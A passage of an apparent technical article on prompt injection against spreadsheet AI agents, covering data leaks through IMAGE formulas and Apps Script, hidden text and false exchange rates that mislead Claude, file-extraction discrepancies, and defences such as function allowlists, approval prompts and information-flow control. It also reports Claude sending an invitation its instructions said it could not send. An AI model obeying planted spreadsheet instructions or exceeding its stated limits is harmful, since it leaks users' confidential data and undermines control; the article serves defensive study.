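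PromptArmor had reported the flaw to OpenAI on May 8. It got an automated reply, wrote again on May 12 and May 18, and published after hearing nothing more. A member of OpenAI's security team replied publicly that the company had overlooked the report because of a gap in its disclosure process. OpenAI removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code, which it said should eliminate the risk to users of the extension. It also promised to review how the extension uses Google's APIs and to check similar features in its other products.

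| | Claude for Excel | Ramp's Sheets AI | ChatGPT for Google Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Wrote an IMAGE formula | Wrote an IMAGE formula | Ran the attacker's script |
| User's approval | Given without seeing the formula | Not required | Required for edits, but the script ran without it |
| What the attacker got | A summary of the open workbook | Figures from the open workbook | 12 workbooks |
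| Vendor's response | A new warning and a new default model | An unspecified fix | Removal of script generation |

Only the Claude and Ramp cases show what an agent can cause by editing cells. In both, the attacker received just the figures that the agent had read and copied into a web address. To get figures from another workbook, the attacker would have had to get the agent to read it first. In the ChatGPT case, once the script was running, it could open the other files without the agent.

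Removing script generation closes the route that led to the 12 workbooks, but wouldn't by itself stop ChatGPT from writing an IMAGE formula like those in the other two cases. Google Sheets does, however, show a permission prompt before a spreadsheet's first external request.

### A flaw in Excel that involved Copilot

In the PromptArmor cases, Excel and Google Sheets worked as designed and the agent misused them. On March 10, 2026, Microsoft fixed a programming error in Excel itself, CVE-2026-26144, that could also make an agent leak data (Microsoft, 2026).

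Microsoft classifies the flaw as cross-site scripting, which occurs when software builds a web page from outside text without first making that text harmless. Part of the text can then run as code, much as exported text can become a formula in CSV injection.

According to Microsoft, an attacker could use a flaw to make Copilot's agent mode, in which the AI assistant edits a workbook, send data out over the network. Microsoft calls this a "zero-click" attack because the user wouldn't have to click anything. It doesn't explain what a malicious workbook would contain or how it would get Copilot to send the data, so it isn't clear whether the attack would involve a formula.

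Other accounts fill this gap with details that Microsoft's advisory doesn't support. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) describes a hidden script inside an Excel file that runs when something processes the file. This would fit the flaw's category, but Microsoft doesn't confirm it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24337 · Microsoft · Office Excel* (2026) states that the flaw is present when a user previews a file and that there is no information about a fixed version. Microsoft's advisory rules out the Preview Pane as an attack route and lists a fix for both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise.

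Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Microsoft scored it 7.5 out of 10, judging that the victim doesn't have to do anything and could lose a lot of confidential data. The database scored it 4.7, assuming that the victim does have to do something and would lose less.

Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaw and considered them unlikely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the next day. The case is good evidence that a flaw in the host application can endanger data through an agent, because Microsoft makes both products and acknowledges the risk. However, outsiders cannot judge from the case how easily an attack would have worked.

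### A supplier that cheats on the exchange rate

An attacker can also profit from making an agent give a wrong answer, even if the agent never contacts a server or edits a cell. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) reports an August 2026 test in which Claude had to choose the cheapest of three cloud hosting providers.

The author invented the providers and put each one's offer in an Excel file. Claude had to read the files, compare the prices for web hosting, storage and computing, and report the result in a fixed format. With the original files, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly chose Thessvane Systems. The author then tried to make Claude choose Krendola Cloud, the most expensive provider.

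In a crude first attempt, the author had Claude Opus write hidden instructions that cited an invented European pricing rule and repeated the main claim seven times. Sonnet 5 noticed the hidden text even at a low reasoning setting. It warned the user, ignored the instructions and chose Thessvane again.

For the second attempt, the author converted Krendola's prices into dollars at the correct rate, so a person reading the offer would see nothing wrong. The other two offers stayed in euros. A cell with white text on a white background gave a false exchange rate of 0.68 euros to the dollar, when the real rate at the time was 0.86. A service priced at $100 would therefore seem to cost €68 instead of €86, or about 21% less.

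Comparing the offers required an exchange rate, and Claude used the one in the file. Sonnet 5 chose Krendola, and so did the larger Opus 5 at its highest effort setting. Opus usually added a note about the rate, which gave the user a chance to notice the mistake. Sonnet usually kept to the required format, which had no place for a note.

The author also tried having Claude check the files for prompt injection before comparing them. Sonnet declared all three files safe, while Opus noticed the white text and flagged Krendola's offer. The author then gave the text a normal color and put it in the lower part of a cell, where Excel didn't display it at the default row height. Opus judged the new file safe, and the comparison again favored Krendola.

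Claude did what the user wanted but got the answer wrong because the exchange rate in the supplier's file was false. ShiftMag calls this prompt injection, but the rate is not an instruction, so teaching a model to ignore instructions in cells wouldn't prevent the mistake. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake if the rate were printed openly in the offer. Getting the exchange rate from a trusted source would stop this trick, but a supplier could falsify any other figure that the agent takes from the file without checking.

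The article describes Sonnet 5 as consistently fooled but gives no success rates. The author's test suite also covers two OpenAI models, but the article doesn't report their results.

Hidden text can corrupt new documents as well as answers. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) describes a document whose hidden instructions made Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter the figures in a financial report and copy the instructions into the report, which could then corrupt the next one. Microsoft tried two fixes, the second a newer model, but the attack still worked in July 2026.

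### When the agent and the user see different numbers

A workbook can mislead an AI system even if all its numbers are visible and it contains no instructions. Li (2026) tested this in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* with a budget whose total was stored as 1,000,000. The cell's number format displayed values in thousands, so Excel showed $1,000. Many programs that extract text from workbooks ignore number formats and return the stored value.

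In October 2026, Li gave the file to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. Seven of the eight reported the larger amount without mentioning the difference in at least nine of their ten trials. The eighth, Google's coding agent Antigravity, made this mistake only once because it usually inspected the file more thoroughly and could report both values.

In a separate experiment, Li gave three models the extracted text directly. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the total with the individual budget items and concluded that the total was correct. The extraction program had ignored the number format on those items too, so they were too large by the same factor and the sum still matched.

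The larger number may not be wrong. Accountants often display figures in thousands, and if they state this in a heading, 1,000,000 is the correct reading. Li found formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of 917 real spreadsheets. A manager might approve a budget that seems to be $1,000, and an agent might then act on a budget of $1,000,000. Li used only a few documents for each kind of attack, so the near-perfect success rate may not hold for other workbooks.

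Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* and found 21 ways to make an Office file display one thing to a person and give software another. Twelve of these are in Excel. One is to store a false result next to a formula. In their example, Excel recalculates the formula and displays 57,299, but a program without a calculation engine reads the 92,874 that the attacker saved.

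All eight spreadsheet extraction tools in the test returned the false result. The authors then built ten realistic documents for each of the 21 methods and sent them to four AI services that accept Office files. Across 8,400 trials, the services repeated the planted information in 48% to 76% of cases, depending on the service. When the authors removed the planted information, none of the services produced it in 840 trials, so the models hadn't guessed it.

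A more capable model was no safer if it received the same text. Liu and colleagues tested three Claude models of different sizes that read Office files through the same software, and the same 16 methods of planting information worked on all three. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, repeated planted information for five more methods through its website than through its API, probably because the two extracted text differently.

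These results apply mainly to agents that read a saved file. An add-in that reads values from a running copy of Excel should avoid the false stored result, because Excel has already recalculated the formula. It could still report 1,000,000 where the user sees $1,000 if it requests the underlying value instead of the displayed text.

### How often the attacks work

PromptArmor's three demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often. The reports don't include the number of attempts or failures for each attack, and none identifies a real victim. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products a company buys, so it benefits from publicity about flaws in those products. But Anthropic, Ramp and OpenAI all changed their products after its reports, which they probably wouldn't have done if the attacks didn't work.

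Several studies have measured how often prompt injection succeeds in other kinds of work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested 22 models on office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on the company's earlier findings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in industrial documents, including some for procurement, which makes it the closest of these studies to the supplier test. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), of the security company Alice, tested eight models in 147 workplace scenarios.

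| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| FrontierBreach | 2.4% to 91.4%, depending on the model |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 65.1% overall, 62.8% for procurement |
| Cohen and Simon Segal | More than half of the scenarios for every model |

The rates differ so much partly because the tests counted different things. The competition counted more than 271,000 attempts, including those by people still working out what to do. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent both did something harmful and concealed it. For *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor chose attacks it already expected to work.

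Newer models generally resist attacks better. In *FrontierBreach*, attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 7.6% against the newer GPT-6 Astra. The rate was 10.0% for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Claude for Excel demonstration used Sonnet 4.5, so the same attack would probably be harder to carry out on a current model.

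Even a low success rate is enough for an attacker who can try many times. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and the attacker sends the same table of industry statistics to 20 companies whose agents all read it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company leaks data is about 64%.

The success rates in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* also support what ShiftMag found with the false exchange rate. Attacks that falsified data succeeded most often in every task, with a 74% success rate in procurement. Attacks that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded between 36% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. Models that have learned to refuse suspicious instructions may still accept false data if it looks plausible.

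No published test seems to measure how often a spreadsheet agent can be tricked into writing a formula that leaks data, so a company choosing between agents has no success rates for this attack to compare. The prompt injection results that AI companies have published cover other tasks. According to VentureBeat, by mid-2026 Anthropic had published results for tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing, OpenAI had published them for connections to other apps, and Google had published none.

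## Which restrictions on a spreadsheet agent work

An agent's edit can have effects outside the workbook in three ways, and few restrictions cover all of them. The agent may write a formula with a side effect, its edit may cause an existing formula to run, or a script, service or person may act on what it wrote.

### Anthropic's list of risky functions

Anthropic has published a list of functions that need the user's confirmation in Claude for Excel. The version online in June 2026 has seven groups:

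| Group | Entries | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| External data fetching | WEBSERVICE, STOCKHISTORY, STOCKSERIES, TRANSLATE, CUBE functions | Get data from a server or database |
| External imports | IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTFEED, FILTERXML | Fetch web data, except FILTERXML |
| Dynamic references | INDIRECT | Look up a cell whose address is calculated |
| Command execution | DDE | Request data from another program, or start it under older settings |
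| Code execution | CALL, EVALUATE, FORMULA | Run compiled code, or turn text into a formula |
| File system access | IMAGE, FILES, DIRECTORY, FOPEN, FWRITE, FCLOSE | List, open or write files, except IMAGE |
| System information | REGISTER.ID, RTD, INFO | Load code, start a component or describe the computer |

Many of these functions do nothing in an ordinary Excel cell. The four IMPORT functions exist only in Google Sheets. FORMULA, DIRECTORY, FOPEN, FWRITE and FCLOSE need an Excel 4.0 macro sheet, and so does CALL in current versions. FILES and EVALUATE work in macro sheets and in defined names. An Excel user would lose almost nothing if all of these were restricted.

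The group names don't reliably show which functions are dangerous. IMAGE is in the file system access group, but it contacts a web server, and it leaked data from Claude for Excel and Ramp's Sheets AI. FILTERXML is in the external imports group, but it only extracts parts of XML text already in the workbook.

Anthropic doesn't explain why INDIRECT is on the list, but it's probably there because it hides which data a formula uses. Suppose a company lets an agent write formulas in a budget, as long as none of them reads the Payroll sheet. A checker can enforce this by reading each formula's references, but not if the formula uses INDIRECT. That formula could fetch a salary and put it in a cell that an existing WEBSERVICE formula sends to a server. Restricting INDIRECT has a drawback, because some financial models use it to switch between scenarios, but CHOOSE can often do the same with references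 that a checker can read.

An October 2025 version of the same page, Anthropic's *Claude for Excel*, listed only WEBSERVICE under external data fetching. Anthropic added the other entries in that group later, although STOCKHISTORY had been in Excel for years. Anthropic's newer documentation, from October 2026, has no list and says only that Claude asks for confirmation before a "risky operation", so users can't tell from it which functions count as risky. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* doesn't name any restricted functions either.

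### Forbidden and permitted lists

A list of forbidden functions allows any function its author didn't think to include. In January 2026, *Bring data into Excel with the new Import Functions* (Zivoni, 2026) announced IMPORTTEXT and IMPORTCSV for beta testers of Excel for Windows. Both functions load a text file into the sheet from a web address or the user's disk, and neither was on Anthropic's list five months later.

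Unlike WEBSERVICE, these functions can read a local file. A second formula could then send the file's contents to a server, much as in the LibreOffice flaw of 2018. According to Microsoft's *IMPORTCSV function*, Excel may ask the user to choose a sign-in method when the file is on the web. The page mentions no such dialog for local files.

A list of permitted functions, by contrast, blocks anything new, whether or not it is dangerous. An update from Exceljet, a website about Excel formulas, names eight newer functions. Four of them can exchange data with something outside the workbook: IMPORTTEXT, IMPORTCSV, TRANSLATE and DETECTLANGUAGE. The others are TRIMRANGE, which trims empty edges from a range, and three functions that search text for patterns. An older forbidden list would let the agent use all eight, while an older permitted list would block them all. A user who needs TRIMRANGE notices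 when the permitted list blocks it and can ask for it, but nobody may notice that the forbidden list has missed a function such as IMPORTCSV until data has left the company.

A list of permitted functions can still cover most financial formulas, which need only arithmetic, conditions, lookups, dates and functions such as SUM, MEDIAN and NPV. It can also include LAMBDA, which adds no side effects of its own, as long as the host application limits how long a formula can run.

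*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) used a permitted list of about 20 operations for formulas that a language model wrote to correct statistical predictions. The list excluded file access, loops and recursion. Of the formulas, 94.2% passed validation on the first attempt, 5.1% needed a second attempt because of syntax errors, and 0.7% needed one because of numerical problems. Those two causes account for all the retries, so the restriction itself apparently caused few failures, if any. Spreadsheet work is more varied, but the result suggests that a model can work within a short list when it knows what the list contains.

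### Checking what a formula calls

The simplest way to enforce either list is to search each formula's text for function names, but this produces both false positives and false negatives. A search for WEBSERVICE flags a harmless formula that displays the word in a label. It misses a formula that calls a defined name, such as TIDYNAME, whose definition uses WEBSERVICE. It can also miss a formula typed into a German copy of Excel, where the function is called WEBDIENST.

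A parser avoids most of these errors. It splits a formula into functions, references, text and operators, as the host application does before calculating it. A checker can then ignore words inside quotation marks and compare the functions with the list. It also checks the definition of each defined name in the formula, then any names used in those definitions, until none are left. It should reject anything it can't parse or identify, including custom functions whose code nobody has reviewed.

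The checker has to repeat this when the agent changes a defined name, because the change affects every formula that uses the name. It also has to check formulas outside the cells, because conditional formatting and data validation rules can contain them, and Claude for Excel can create both kinds of rule.

Even a perfect check of the formulas an agent writes would miss those already in the workbook, which the agent can trigger by typing a number into a cell they depend on. Before the agent starts, the checker should list the external-data functions in the whole workbook, and a person should decide whether to remove them or prevent the agent from editing the cells they depend on.

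Ordinary code must enforce a restriction, because a language model can disregard a rule in its instructions. In 2026, the security company Pluto Security inspected the data that Claude's Office add-ins sent to Anthropic. In Excel and PowerPoint, Claude's instructions stated that it couldn't send messages or connect to outside services. The same request included tools for Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack, because the user had connected those accounts elsewhere. In PowerPoint, Claude first declined to send a calendar invitation, then sent it after the user asked a follow-up question.

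In that test the user asked for the action, so it doesn't prove that a hidden instruction in a cell would also work. But Anthropic told Pluto Security that the text was product guidance, not a security control. Leaving a tool out of the request would be a much firmer limit.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes putting such rules in the system that stores the data, so that they apply to every agent. For spreadsheets, that would be the host application. Excel or Google Sheets could refuse external-data functions in an agent's edits, whichever company made the agent. Agent vendors would also no longer need to keep their own parsers in line with Excel's.

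### What an approval prompt can show

An approval prompt interferes with useful work less than a ban does, because the user can still allow a formula that fetches an exchange rate. How well it works depends on when it appears and what the user sees. PromptArmor suspects that a language model decides when to display the warning in Claude for Excel, which would explain why it didn't always appear. If so, a check that parses the formula would be more reliable, because it gives the same result for the same formula every time.

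Displaying the full formula isn't enough by itself. PromptArmor found that the warning didn't show characters that are valid in text but invisible on screen. An attacker can have the agent encode confidential figures in these characters, so that the address in the warning looks like that of an ordinary picture. Software can easily fix this by rejecting such characters or displaying their codes.

PromptArmor also suggests that an attacker could use an address on a reputable site that redirects elsewhere. Microsoft says Excel's IMAGE function blocks redirects, so this should fail there, but it might work with other functions.

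When a formula builds its address from B2, the prompt displays "B2" instead of the cell's contents, which can change after the user approves. A better prompt would show the server's name and the text the formula is about to send. It would also appear again if the formula started reading a different kind of data.

*RTBAS* (2025) tried something similar for agents in general. Its confirmation requests include the category of private data involved, because a user willing to share a credit card number to book a flight might not want to share a social security number. Its best method identified exactly the right categories for 70.0% of tool calls, compared with 56.7% for a system that assumed every call could leak everything. Because it was wrong on the other 30%, its labels are useful to the user but not a safe basis for automatic approval.

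People also stop reading prompts that appear too often. The add-in GPT for Excel and Sheets asks only once per session, according to PromptArmor's overview of AI spreadsheet tools, and that approval covers later edits. This is convenient, but the user is approving formulas the agent hasn't written yet. Prompts probably work best combined with a permitted list, so that the agent can write ordinary formulas freely and the user sees a prompt only for the few that contact something outside the spreadsheet.

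### Writing values only

If the agent's tool always writes in raw mode, the agent can't write a formula. This stops the IMAGE attacks completely, without a list of allowed or blocked functions.

An agent that can write only values loses much of its usefulness for financial work. It can fill in a form or update an assumption, but it can't build a forecast or extend one to another year. It may also calculate an answer itself and write the result where a formula belongs. Anthropic lists finding "hardcoded values that should be formulas" among the uses of Claude for Excel, which suggests the problem is already common in spreadsheets that people build.

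The tool should refuse to overwrite a formula with a value. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of agents on business spreadsheets, includes an instruction not to change any cell that already contains a value unless the task requires it. An agent could ignore that instruction, but a tool that accepts writes only in a range the user has selected would enforce the same rule.

The values an agent writes can still have effects outside the spreadsheet. They can change what an existing formula sends, alter the results of a lookup table or mark an invoice as paid. They can also contain a prompt injection for the next agent that reads the sheet.

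### Calculating without a network

Another option is to let the agent write any formula but calculate the workbook in an engine without internet access. A formula that calls a server then returns an error, and no data leaves the machine. Recalculation also replaces the false stored results that Liu and colleagues planted next to formulas. But live data doesn't load, and the engine may lack some Excel functions, as LibreOffice lacked LAMBDA in 2024.

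The formulas can still run later, when someone opens the finished workbook on a connected computer. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes the same kind of delay in another office agent. Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images loaded from outside servers, so data leaked when the user opened the messages.

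Isolated calculation is therefore a good way to test a workbook, but the formulas need a separate check before the file leaves the isolated environment. If the agent returns only the calculated values, nothing in the file can run, but the user gets a table of results instead of a working model. The isolation also needs testing, since Check Point Research found a hidden route out of the container in which ChatGPT runs code.

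### Blocking outgoing requests

Blocking Excel's requests on the user's computer applies to both the agent's formulas and those already in the workbook. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* recommended restricting outgoing traffic from Office programs as a temporary measure for people who couldn't install the March 2026 update immediately. A complete block also stops stock prices and other live data, but a company can keep the sources it uses by allowing requests to a list of approved servers.

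For Google Sheets, the company has to use Google's own list of approved addresses instead.

Neither kind of block stops an agent that has other ways to communicate. When Claude for Excel uses a connected service such as Slack, the request goes through Anthropic's servers, according to Pluto Security. The user's company firewall detects a connection to Anthropic, which it has to allow for the add-in to work. Web searches can also leak confidential figures through the search terms. PromptArmor advises companies to turn off web search where this is a risk. The agent then can't look up a tax rate or a competitor's results, so the user has to supply them.

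### Keeping untrusted data apart

PromptArmor also recommends keeping untrusted data out of workbooks that contain sensitive data. In its demonstrations, the agent could read the attacker's instructions and the confidential figures in the same task. The attack depends on those instructions and can steal little if the agent has no access to confidential data.

Keeping untrusted data in a separate file doesn't guarantee that it stays out of a conversation about other files. Anthropic's June documentation says that conversations in Excel carry over from one workbook to another, and its newer documentation says that a single conversation can include the user's workbook, presentation, document and inbox. If Claude reads a downloaded table in one file and a financial model in another, it may have both in the same conversation. To separate them, the user needs to start a new conversation, and any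 saved instructions or logs should not carry the untrusted text into it.

People import outside data to use it with their own. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains two methods that make this less risky. The first divides the work between two models. One plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted data directly. The other reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values. In a spreadsheet, the second model could read a downloaded table and return five growth rates, which the tool would put in cells the first model had already chosen. An instruction hidden in the table would never reach the model that can write formulas.

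The second method is information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data by its source and blocks it from places where that label isn't allowed. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, so the agent can't remove the label by copying or summarizing the data. *Trident* (2026) applies this to an invoice. The amount that a model extracts from the invoice stays untrusted, but the payment rule accepts it as the amount to pay, up to a limit, and doesn't let it be used as the recipient.

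A spreadsheet tool could use similar rules. For example, it might accept untrusted numbers between 0% and 12% in the cells for benchmark rates, but require formulas, web addresses and bank details to come from a trusted source.

These rules are harder to apply when one sheet has several readers. *APPA* (2026) includes a test in which an invoice's reference number contains a confidential code. The agent has to email the invoice's status to a finance manager and a routine update to the whole company. Blocking all email after the agent reads the invoice would prevent the leak, but it would also block the update. The software therefore has to track what each message contains and who will receive it. The same would apply to a summary sheet that other departments can open.

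### Working on a copy

Anthropic advises users to start with a trusted copy of a workbook before asking Claude for extensive edits, and OpenAI recommends duplicating important files first. Both mainly want mistakes to be reversible, but working on a copy can also keep the agent from triggering automations. For example, a service that sends a receipt whenever a row in the original changes to "Paid" won't send one when the agent edits a copy that the service doesn't monitor.

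The user has to check this. A service may monitor a whole folder, and a copied Google spreadsheet includes its attached scripts. Formulas also work in a copy, so an IMAGE formula can leak data from it as easily as from the original.

An approved change has its outside effects when the user moves it to the original. Comparing the copy with the original at that point shows every changed cell, including one in the status column that the user hadn't asked the agent to touch. But the comparison takes time and becomes harder if colleagues have edited the original in the meantime. A copy suits large, occasional revisions better than a sheet that changes all day.

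### One task with three configurations

Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue has a financial model that projects revenue five years ahead. A user downloads a table of industry growth rates. The agent has to copy the rates into a benchmark sheet, calculate their median and use it as the growth assumption. The agent has no connectors, web search or scripts, and it writes directly to the original workbook.

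| | Unrestricted formulas | Permitted functions only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in the benchmark rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate a median that updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch new rates from a website | Yes | No | No |
| Write a formula that sends figures to a server | Yes | No | No |
| Change what an existing formula sends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set off an automation that reads the sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
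| Write a formula that freezes the workbook | Yes | Yes, without a time limit | No |
| Put in a wrong growth rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Limiting the agent to permitted functions is the best choice for this task. The agent needs only MEDIAN and a few references, and the user loses only automatic downloads. Limiting it to values would prevent very little additional harm, and the median would become a fixed number that nobody can trace back to the table. That restriction would suit a job that needs no formulas, such as copying customer messages into a log.

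The last row of the table is the same for all three because a wrong rate can enter the model without any special function. If the true median is 8%, the model projects fifth-year revenue of about $58.8 million. If someone has altered the downloaded table so that the median is 18%, the agent still does its job correctly, but the projection is $91.5 million.

A 12% limit on the benchmark cells would reject the false 18% median, but an attacker who guessed the limit could set the median to exactly 12%. The projection would then be $70.5 million, still $11.7 million too high. A tighter limit would catch more false figures but also reject more real ones in a year when the industry grew quickly. Checking the median against a second source would catch either false median, as long as that source isn't in the same download.
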